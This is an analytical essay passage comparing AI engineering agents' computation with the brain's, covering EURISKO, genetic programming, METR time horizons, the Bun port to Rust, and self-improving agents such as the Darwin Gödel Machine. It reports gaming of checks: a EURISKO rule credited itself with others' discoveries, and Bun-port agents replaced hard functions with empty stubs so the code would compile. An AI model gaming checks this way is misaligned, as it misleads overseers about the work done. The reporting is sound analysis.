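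One early design program first generated designs without heuristics. Each took 0.9 seconds, and about one in 10,000 was valuable. Adding about a hundred heuristics slowed the program to 30 seconds per design but raised the success rate to one in ten.

Without heuristics: 10,000 designs × 0.9 seconds = 9,000 seconds per valuable design

With heuristics: 10 designs × 30 seconds = 300 seconds per valuable design

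On these figures, the heuristics cut the computation needed for each valuable design by a factor of 30. The saving may have been far larger, because elsewhere in the article Lenat and colleagues put the success rate without heuristics below one in a billion. They can't have measured that rate directly, since a few thousand hours at 0.9 seconds per design covers only about ten million designs. Either way, a few rules replaced a lot of searching, much as knowledge of chemistry did in Dendral.

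Most of the early successes came from a single heuristic: make a design more symmetric. When EURISKO applied it to a standard transistor, the result was a component that performed two logical operations at once and could be packed together in all directions. Gibbons successfully built it in April 1982. He had already invented another of the program's designs himself. EURISKO had therefore done some of the work of a specialist in a new field, although people had chosen the cubes, written the simulator and decided which properties made a component valuable.

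### How self-modification went wrong

EURISKO is the closest thing in this period to a seed AI, because it could change the rules it used to find new rules. One newly created heuristic quickly reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat found that it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers after other rules made valuable discoveries. Because the rules could change any of EURISKO's code, including any ordinary safeguard, Lenat had to put a small part of the program where they couldn't modify it.

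Another heuristic was to delete every rule that EURISKO had created. EURISKO had created this heuristic too, and happened to delete it early, before it did much damage.

Lenat had also stored the program's main control procedure as records, intending EURISKO to improve it. Every attempt produced bugs. While modifying other parts of its code, the program introduced an error that made it treat a chip's right edge as joined upside down to its left edge. It then reported a compact memory cell that would work only on a Möbius strip, a loop with a half twist.

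Some smaller changes worked. EURISKO found that one LISP equality test was faster than another, and sometimes sped up its own code by substituting the faster one. But most substitutions of this kind were useless or harmful.

### Why it stalled

Lenat's earlier program, AM, discovered mathematical concepts by making small random changes to short pieces of LISP code. Lenat explains that the altered code often defined another sensible concept because LISP suits mathematics so well. As the definitions grew longer, random changes usually broke them, and Johnson reports that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to below 10%.

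Heuristics were even harder to alter, because some had conditions or actions more than a page long. Lenat divided each rule among many specialised slots, which reduced the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Changes then produced useful rules much more often. But in about 500 hours of work on mathematics, EURISKO found only 11 valuable new heuristics, and none was a powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory.

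Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, identified another problem after partly rebuilding both programs. He argued that a program can keep making discoveries only if it can use its new concepts to build further ones. AM arrived at numbers with a rule that replaced every item in a list with the same symbol, which made all lists of the same length identical. The rule worked by comparing the contents of lists, and because the new lists had no distinct contents to compare, the rule never made another discovery.

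A faster computer would not have fixed either problem. EURISKO also needed people to enter new concepts and starting heuristics for every field, according to the LessWrong article on it. This need led Lenat to collect everyday knowledge in CYC.

Outsiders could not check much of this for decades because Lenat kept the code private. In 2023 a programmer using the name White_Flame reported finding it in public archives (*Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*). A version that seveno4 posted as *EURISKO* on the code-sharing site GitHub now runs on modern computers. The tournament victories and Gibbons's component are stronger evidence than Lenat's account of how much the program did by itself, because the victories were public and the component was a physical object.

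### Breeding designs

Genetic programming uses much less explicit knowledge than EURISKO. It imitates evolution, with designs in place of organisms:

1. People choose the available parts and write a fitness test, which gives each design a score.
2. The computer creates a population of random designs.
3. It simulates every design and scores it.
4. It selects designs to reproduce, favouring those with better scores.
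5. It makes a new generation by copying some designs, swapping pieces between pairs of others (crossover), and making random changes (mutation).
6. It returns to the third step, until a design meets the specification or time runs out.

*Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) describes a filter, designed by genetic programming, that lets low-frequency signals through and blocks high ones. The best circuit in the first generation had a single working component, a capacitor that filtered the signal slightly. Random designs with several working parts are rarely good, because all the parts have to be in the right places and have compatible values. Later generations built on the capacitor, and the final circuit was a ladder with seven rungs. It met the specification and infringed a patent that George Campbell had obtained in 1917.

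Koza called a result "human-competitive" if it met any of eight criteria, such as matching a patented invention or winning a competition against people. In 2003, *Routine Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence by Means of Genetic Programming* reported 36 such results from genetic programming. Fourteen duplicated what a patented twentieth-century invention did or infringed its patent, and six did the same for inventions patented after January 1, 2000. Two others were new inventions that qualified for a patent. By 2010 Koza had counted 76 results, including other groups' work, such as an antenna for a NASA spacecraft.

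Matching a patent is a demanding test in one respect, because patent examiners had already judged the invention new and not obvious. The program also usually found its own solution. When Koza's group tried to match six recent circuit patents and six lens patents, only one design in each set infringed the original patent. The others either used the inventor's principle in a different structure or solved the problem another way.

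In another respect, the test was easier than the inventor's job, because Koza's group started with a specification that someone had already met. They knew that a solution existed and roughly what parts it needed, whereas Campbell had to recognise that such a filter was worth inventing. The two new inventions are better evidence because nobody had found them before. Both involve controllers, which keep a machine or industrial process at a chosen setting. One is a set of rules for adjusting a standard type of controller, and the other is three controllers of a new type. Both outperformed the established methods.

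### More computing power, better designs

Koza also compared the results with the computers his group had used. A cycle is one tick of a processor's clock, and a petacycle is 10¹⁵ cycles. Converted from petacycles per day to cycles per second, his figures are:

| Computer | Years in use | Cycles per second | Human-competitive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One LISP machine | 1987–1994 | 2.5 × 10⁷ | 0 |
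| 64 transputers | 1994–1997 | 2 × 10⁸ | 2 |
| 64-processor Parsytec | 1995–2000 | 5 × 10⁹ | 12 |
| 70 Alpha processors | 1999–2001 | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 2 |
| 1,000 Pentium II processors | 2000–2002 | 3.5 × 10¹¹ | 12 |

The last computer was 13,900 times as fast as the first. The group also ran it about nine times longer than usual to produce the two new inventions, so the total computation increased by a factor of about 130,000. Over the same period, the results progressed from solutions to toy problems to designs that matched old patents, then recent patents, and finally to new inventions.

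This pattern suggests that more computation helped, but its effect can't be separated from that of the group's fifteen additional years of experience. The number of results also did not rise steadily with speed. Still, the pattern counts against the idea that good design takes almost no computation given a suitable method. It is weaker evidence that computers must match the brain, since even the Pentium cluster, counting one cycle as one FLOP, ran at less than 1/28 of the lowest figure in Carlsmith's mechanistic range.

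### A month on the cluster, fourteen minutes of a brain

The run that produced the new controllers and tuning rules took 28.8 days on the Pentium cluster, which performed 30 petacycles a day:

30 × 10¹⁵ cycles per day × 28.8 days = 8.64 × 10¹⁷ cycles

8.64 × 10¹⁷ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁵ FLOP/s = 864 seconds, or about 14 minutes

The second line again assumes one FLOP per cycle, which means the whole run used as much computation as a brain does in 14 minutes at Carlsmith's best guess of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A brain would need 24 hours at 10¹³ FLOP/s, or less than nine seconds at 10¹⁷. The runs that matched the six recent circuit patents took only about 80 hours and 10¹⁷ cycles, equivalent to 100 seconds of brain computation at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

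Cycles and FLOP are only roughly comparable. In one cycle a processor may do several arithmetic operations, or none because it is moving data, choosing its next instruction or waiting for memory. Koza warned that useful computation per cycle varies considerably between machines. A Pentium II could do at most about one ordinary FLOP per cycle, so 14 minutes is probably too high. The same conversion would give a figure that is far too low for a modern processor.

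The cluster did few operations in total, whereas Vinge's slow mind would save no computation. An engineer working on the problem for one 40-hour week would use 144,000 seconds of brain time, about 170 times the computation of the run. The figure for the run excludes the time Koza's group spent preparing the problem and any earlier runs that failed. It includes the simulations, which took up most of the computer time in most of this work. Human engineers also use simulators, so the search apart from simulation took even less computation by comparison.

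### Chess without general intelligence

Deep Blue is a similar case outside engineering. It beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else, although in 1979 the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter had guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. On Moravec's figures, it ran at about 1/300 of Carlsmith's best guess for the brain's computing speed. This is a good reason to distrust intuitions about which skills need general intelligence. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, while an engineer often has to find out what counts as a good result.

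### What people had to supply

In all these programs, people chose how to represent the problem and what counted as success. The representation sometimes took little effort. To design lenses, Koza's group used the ordinary table in which optical engineers list glass surfaces and the distances between them. The group added no laws of optics, but the simulator, which other people had written, already contained them. Lenat pointed out that a discovery program can't go beyond its simulator, so one that experiments in a simulated Newtonian world might rediscover Newton's laws but never Einstein's.

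The fitness test was a harder limit. Koza acknowledged that it generally leaves out some of what an inventor considers, consciously or not. For the drug pump that keeps cracking, genetic programming could search for a stronger case, but only after someone had decided that strength was the problem. If the test didn't also check whether nurses could hang up the case, one that they couldn't hang up would score just as well.

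None of these programs kept improving itself either. Some researchers bred programs that could change their own structure while running, but the breeding procedure stayed the same. (Genetic programming makes changes at random, while some later systems use a language model to propose them.) EURISKO did change its own methods, but Lenat found that testing a new rule took about ten times as much work as testing a new concept, because the program might have to create and test a dozen concepts to judge the rule.

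The same difficulty would have made self-improvement computationally demanding for Koza's system. If it had tried 1,000 changes to its own breeding procedure and tested each on a dozen circuit problems, at 10¹⁷ cycles per problem, it would have needed 1.2 × 10²¹ cycles. That is equivalent to two weeks of computation by a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a small part of a human career, but it would have taken the Pentium cluster about 110 years.

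## How much computation do today's AI engineers use?

Koza's cluster could search for a circuit only after people had set up the problem. The coding agents of 2026 are much closer to the general engineering agents that the parity dispute is about. They run on large language models, and anyone can estimate how much computation an agent uses if the developer has published the size of its model.

### One agent at work

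A language model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter for each token it reads or writes. The earlier estimate for PaLM relied on this rule of thumb of 2 FLOP per active parameter per token.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, a model for coding and agent work, in January 2026. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. It has about a trillion of them, but only 32 billion are active for any one token, because the network sends each token through a few of its many specialised parts. At 100 tokens a second, the rule gives

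2 FLOP × 32 × 10⁹ parameters × 100 tokens per second = 6.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s.

That is less than 1/150 of Carlsmith's best guess for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. It is also below 10¹³ FLOP/s, the bottom of his mechanistic range, so the result holds whichever figure in that range is right.

The answer depends on whether Kimi K2.5 counts as an engineer. Moonshot reported that the model fixed about three-quarters of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test drawn from real software projects. Fixing known bugs is a small, well-defined part of engineering, and the best closed models can do much more.

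The rate of computation also depends on how fast the agent runs. A hundred tokens a second is about 75 words a second, far faster than anyone types. An agent running at a tenth of that speed would use a tenth of the FLOP/s, but like Vinge's slow mind, it would need just as many operations to finish the same job. A fair comparison should therefore count the operations in a whole job as well as the rate.

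### What the rule leaves out

An AI engineer working on a large program has to keep a lot of text in view, and the rule doesn't include the computation this takes. In a step called attention, the model compares each new token with the earlier ones. In a model with 60 layers that compares lists of 8,000 numbers in each, comparing a new token with one earlier token and adding in the result takes about 32,000 FLOP per layer, or 1.9 million in all. With 100,000 earlier tokens in view, attention takes 1.9 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, three times as much as Kimi K2.5's parameters do.

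Adding that to the earlier figure gives 2.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range but under 3% of his best guess. Some developers skip most of the comparisons, while others, including Moonshot, store earlier tokens in a compressed form that saves memory but can take several times more arithmetic. Even if attention took four times as much computation, the total would stay below a tenth of Carlsmith's best guess.

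Memory is a bigger problem. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter. An H100, a processor that Nvidia introduced in 2022, holds 80 gigabytes and can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so holding the model takes at least seven H100s. Together they can do about 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, several times Carlsmith's best guess for the brain, although a single agent uses about a thousandth of that.

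By Vinge's standard of hardware power, this AI engineer runs on a machine more powerful than the human brain. But it needs the machine's seven processors mostly for their memory. The operator can use the spare computing capacity to run many agents at once, and a computer with slower processors and enough memory could run the same model more slowly.

The rule also doesn't account for how much an agent reads before it writes, how often it fails and starts again, or how many agents share the work. Those have to be measured on actual jobs.

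### How long a job can an agent finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known estimates and explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times skilled professionals on most of its tasks, which are mainly in software. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from how long a task takes a human. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50%.

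The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

By 2026 the agents were becoming too capable for the test to measure reliably. METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) pointed out that the uncertainty ranged from 5 to 66 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even an expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

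In November, METR published results from a new set of much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can handle doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

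These tasks are more clearly defined than most engineering. Those in the older set were self-contained, and a computer could check the answers. Agents did worse when METR gave them tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. This supports the critics who think open-ended engineering requires more of the mind's abilities than programming does.

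Success rates inside AI companies are lower too. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports figures OpenAI released on its own research. The company's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing code for running finished models.

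Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data and similar figures from Google to estimate the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. The estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. METR's 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, was four hours. Part of the gap may arise because the people METR timed knew no more about each task than a new hire would. Someone familiar with the code would finish sooner, so a task that METR rates at 16 hours may take an experienced engineer far less time.

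Failures add to the computation per finished job. If each attempt has an independent 35% chance of success, an agent needs about three attempts on average. But retrying often doesn't work. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

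### Porting Bun

At Carlsmith's best guess, a person's brain does this much computation in 16 hours of work:

16 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s = 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

To compare an agent with that, we need to know how many tokens it uses on a job of the same length. One of the few large projects with a published token count is the rewrite of Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, described the work in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so he was writing about his employer's product.

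Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a programming language in which programmers manage memory themselves. Memory mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. The compiler for Rust, another language, catches many of these mistakes before a program can run. Sumner thought translating Bun by hand would take three engineers who already knew the code about a year, and he would never have asked them to do it.

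Sumner used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. After three hours of discussion about how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, the model wrote a translation guide. Sumner tried the guide on three files before starting on all 1,448. He divided the work among about 64 copies of the model, arranged in small loops. In each loop, one copy wrote the code, two others looked for bugs, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong.

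The first complete draft did not work. After Sumner reorganised the code, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the copies divided among themselves. The next step was to pass Bun's test suite, which makes more than a million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23.

Sumner had to intervene several times. Early on, the copies kept overwriting each other's work, and later they got code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones. Each time, he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. After 11 days the new version passed every test on all six types of computer that Bun supports. It introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed, and corrected 128 old ones.

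The job took 5.9 billion tokens of new input and 690 million tokens of output, so the model read more than eight tokens for each one it wrote. It also reread 72 billion tokens whose calculations it had already stored. Those add to the cost of attention but don't have to go through the parameters again. Leaving them out, the total is about 6.6 billion tokens. Three engineers working 2,000 hours each would put in 6,000 hours, so

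6.6 × 10⁹ tokens ÷ 6,000 hours × 16 hours ≈ 18 million tokens for a 16-hour job.

Anthropic has not published the size of Claude Fable 5. If a model with 32 billion active parameters had used the same number of tokens, a 16-hour job would have taken about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 2% of the brain's 5.8 × 10¹⁹. Adding attention over 100,000 tokens, as in the earlier example, raises this to about 8%. That is a smaller advantage than the run-time figure suggests, because the agents read so much and checked everything twice. (A model of Kimi K2.5's ability might also have needed many more tokens, or failed altogether.)

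Together, the 64 copies processed about 7,000 tokens a second on average over the 11 days. At that rate, a model with only 72 billion active parameters would reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the team may have run well above one brain's rate. But it also did in 264 hours what Sumner thought would take 6,000 hours of human work, which would require about 23 engineers working around the clock.

The token count leaves out much of the work people did. If Sumner spent ten hours a day supervising, his brain did about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, equal to the parameter computation a 32-billion-parameter model would have needed for the entire port. The old program also specified exactly what the new one had to do, and people had spent years building the test suite. The agents never had to work out what Bun's users wanted, the kind of problem the drug pump posed.

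When a company doesn't publish its token count, we can roughly estimate it from the bill. Sumner put the cost of the Bun port at about $165,000, or about $25 per million tokens of new input and output. If another company spent $120,000 on a similar project, at the same prices and with the same mix of tokens, it would have used about 4.8 billion such tokens. But the bill doesn't measure how much of the thinking the company's engineers did, which could have been much more if the project took ten times as many days as the port.

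### When the job is research

Tokens can be a small part of the computation when an engineer has to run experiments. METR studied this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from 45 minutes to less than two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that a further 1% speedup takes a person about 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that fail. METR based this estimate on interviews and a model's assessment of each record.

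METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on an already fast version. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models made no real progress. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, a 1% gain takes about $2,500 of a person's time.

The budget covered both the agents and their experiments. If half of it went to renting processors for the experiments at $3 an hour, and each processor did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s, the experiments in one run used 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is about forty times the computation a brain does in 16 hours. The rental price and the split are guesses, and human contestants run experiments too. Still, for this sort of work, how efficiently the engineer thinks may matter less than how many experiments it needs.

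### Training compared with a lifetime

Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, because the computer has to work out how to adjust each parameter as well as process the text. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on about 30 trillion tokens of text and images in two stages:

6 FLOP × 32 × 10⁹ parameters × 30 × 10¹² tokens ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This leaves out later training by trial and error, called reinforcement learning, and any trial models.

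Companies usually keep secret how much computation they use to train their closed models. But in December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some of the most capable in the world (Kaplan 2026). Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also took less than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison 2025).

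Kaplan gave only an upper limit, but Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, has hinted at a lower limit. Anthropic wants regulators to cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶, and McCandlish said that this might bring more Claude models under the rules, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. So at least some Claude models were probably trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. McCandlish also said that outsiders generally overestimate how much computation Anthropic uses to train Claude.

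A human brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first thirty years on Carlsmith's best guess, but the comparison changes completely across his range:

| One brain (FLOP/s) | Thirty years (FLOP) | Kimi K2.5's training as a multiple | A 10²⁶ FLOP run as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 600 | 10,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 6 | 100 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 0.06 | 1 |

Except at the high end of estimates for the brain, machines needed more computation to learn engineering than people do. They also needed hardware much faster than a brain. A computer running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's best guess for a brain, would take about 190 years to train Kimi K2.5 and 3,000 years to do 10²⁶ FLOP. To do 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, a developer needs hardware about 13,000 times as fast.

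One objection is that evolution shaped the brain a child starts with, while a neural network starts with random numbers. Counting evolution's computation would make any machine's training look tiny, since Cotra's 2020 forecast put the total for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history at around 10⁴¹ FLOP. But most of that computation took place in worms, fish and other animals and had nothing to do with engineering. The genome, which carries evolution's results to each child, also holds only about 750 megabytes. That is enough for a good plan of the brain and good rules for learning, but much too little for the trillions of connection strengths in an adult brain.

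A language model also benefits from evolution, since people with evolved brains designed it and wrote the text it learned from. An engineering student learns in a few years what took earlier engineers centuries to discover, and a model learns it from the same books, so it would be unfair to count the earlier engineers' thinking only toward the human's computation.

People and AI models differ in how much they learn from the same material. A person who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 330 million words by the age of thirty. The first stage of Kimi K2.5's training alone used more than 30,000 times as much text. People also learn from seeing and handling things, but a machine that learned as much from each sentence as a student does could presumably manage with far less training.

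Another objection builds on Drexler's point that one training run can serve any number of copies, whereas every human engineer has to grow up separately. If copies of a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP do the work of a hundred engineers, the training comes to 10²⁴ FLOP per engineer, the same as a brain's computation over a human lifetime. If they do the work of a million, it comes to 10²⁰ FLOP, about a day of one brain's computation. This is a good reason to think that AI engineers will be cheap, but it has little bearing on whether computers must match the brain first, because the developer has to do all 10²⁶ FLOP before the first copy can work.

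### How large would a closed model have to be?

The companies behind the best closed models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, don't publish the models' sizes, so the comparisons with Kimi K2.5 might not hold for the most capable AI engineers. The table shows how many active parameters a model would need to use as much computation as the brain, first for one agent producing 100 tokens a second and then for the Bun port. These thresholds would be somewhat lower if the table also counted the computation used for attention.

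| One brain (FLOP/s) | To equal one brain's rate | To equal the engineers' brains on the Bun port |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 50 billion | 16 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | 5 trillion | 1.6 trillion |
| 10¹⁷ | 500 trillion | 160 trillion |

On the lowest estimate, agents have probably already lost their advantage. Even a model with 32 billion active parameters would have used twice as much computation on Bun as the three engineers' brains.

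On Carlsmith's best guess, a closed model would need 5 trillion active parameters to reverse the run-time result, about 150 times as many as Kimi K2.5. Kaplan's training figure makes that unlikely for most Claude models. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that a developer with a fixed training budget does best with about 20 tokens per parameter. If N is the number of active parameters, a 10²⁶ FLOP budget then gives

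6 × N × 20N = 10²⁶, so N ≈ 0.9 trillion.

At 100 tokens a second, a model of that size runs at 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, less than a fifth of Carlsmith's best guess. By the same formula, a model with 5 trillion active parameters would take 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, thirty times Kaplan's limit.

Kaplan said only "most", so the largest models may be exceptions. Sumner puts Claude Fable 5 in the same class as Claude Mythos, and outsiders guessed that training Mythos Preview took about 10²⁷ FLOP. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a model trained with that much computation could have 2.9 trillion active parameters. One agent would still run below 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but the whole Bun port would have taken nearly twice as much computation as the engineers' brains.

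The real number is probably much smaller, because developers usually train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter to make the model cheaper to run. Moonshot used more than 900. At that ratio, 10²⁷ FLOP would train a model with about 0.4 trillion active parameters. For the Bun port, the computation from those parameters would have been about a quarter of that of the three engineers' brains.

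## Are AI engineers already redesigning themselves?

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on Bun, so when copies of Claude translated Bun into Rust, they were rebuilding part of the software that Claude works in. This is a shallow kind of self-reengineering, and a person chose the job. AI systems have also changed the code that trains them and the chips they run on. In each case it matters who set the goal and whether the improved system made the next improvement.

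### An agent that edits its own code

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can prove this about a practical AI system. A new tool for running tests, for example, might help one language model and hinder another. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with an experiment.

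Their system starts with one simple coding agent, a language model that can type commands and edit files. It then repeats a loop:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own attempts at a coding test and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
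4. The system tries the new agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The last step keeps the search from getting stuck. Two ancestors of the best agent scored worse than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it was given, up from 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves tools for viewing and replacing a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and had learned to try several solutions and pick the best.

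The SWE-bench gain is too large to be luck, which would typically move a score on 200 tasks by only three or four percentage points. Luck did inflate the Polyglot result at first. The winner scored 38% on the 50 tasks used to select it, but 30.7% on the full test.

The changes also helped when the agent ran on other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the system had not used during the search, the original agent scored 19% and the evolved agent scored 59.5%.

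Lenat found that testing a new rule in EURISKO took about ten times as much work as testing a new concept. As a shortcut, Zhang and colleagues used an agent's coding score to estimate how well it could improve itself, since editing an agent's code is itself a coding task. They checked this by running a version in which the original agent made all the changes. Progress in that version soon tapered off, which suggests that the evolved agents were better at improving agents. This is strong self-improvement in Yampolskiy's sense, though on a small scale.

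One weakness of the shortcut is that fixing a reported bug takes different skills from deciding what an agent needs next. The system also couldn't change its language model, its tests or the rules for choosing parent agents. After a run of about two weeks, its best agent only roughly matched the best hand-designed open-source agent. Part of the gain from trying several solutions to each task comes from using more compute at run time.

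Other systems avoid some of these restrictions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This addresses the weakness in the shortcut, because an agent that scores modestly may still produce excellent descendants.

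### Faster training and a smaller circuit

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, works much like Koza's genetic programming, except that a language model changes the programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how the system keeps a population of programs, gives some of the better ones to the language model to modify, and scores the results. Random mutation usually breaks a program, but a language model can propose an edit that a programmer might have tried.

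The user must supply a problem description, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each attempt. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs that rank near the top go back into the population.

Google has used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data centre scheduling, matrix multiplication and circuit design among the applications. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also sped up one operation used in training Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve runs on, by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit as well, and Google planned to include the change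 in a future version of its AI chip, the TPU.

This goes further than the Darwin Gödel Machine in one respect, because Gemini helped shorten the training of later Gemini models. But the reduction was small. A 23% speedup cuts an operation's time by about 19%, so if that cut the total training time by 1%, the operation had taken up only about 5% of it. Halving the training time would take about 70 successive 1% reductions. Still, 1% of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run is 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as a brain does in thirty years on Carlsmith's best guess.

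AI models can achieve much larger speedups on code that nobody has optimised. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Anthropic warns against treating these figures as real training speedups, because they depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

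People still do much of the work on the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions.

### One model training another

Language models have also helped train other models. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, saving researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's 81-page safety document for the release doesn't mention this contribution.

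In principle, a model could also edit another model's weights directly. For example, a large model could rewrite some of a small model's parameters and make it much better at mathematics.

That would be a deep change, but to a different model. The large model's own weights would be the same as before, so it would be no better at editing weights. For the process to be recursive, the improved small model would have to make the next edit. A strong model can also improve a weak one more easily than it can improve its equal, because it may only have to pass on abilities it already has. To improve its own mathematics this way, the large model would have to find weights that encode an ability it doesn't yet have.

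### What the laboratories count

Most AI development involves people and models working together, and the companies measure the models' share in different ways.

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. This is the share of lines reaching production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company considers it conservative because its tracing has gaps and other software wrote some of the remaining lines. The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

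Even if AI wrote 100% of the code, we wouldn't know from that how much faster the research was going. Suppose writing code used to take 40% of a researcher's time and now takes none. The same work then takes 60% as long, so the researcher is about 1.7 times as fast. The rest of the job limits the speedup. At Anthropic, for example, engineers already can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

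In September Anthropic announced that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, up from none in February. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's Claude is building its own next version, company says* (2026) defines leading a task as being able to complete most of it from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. "Leading" is a generous word, because a person still decides that the task is worth doing and writes the prompt. Claude also collaborates on about 90% of the work, meaning that it does large parts under close direction.

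In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. However, running time doesn't measure how much useful work an agent does. In the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote.

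OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its AI "intern" is a general engineering agent that works on AI, and people at OpenAI still decide which ideas to pursue.

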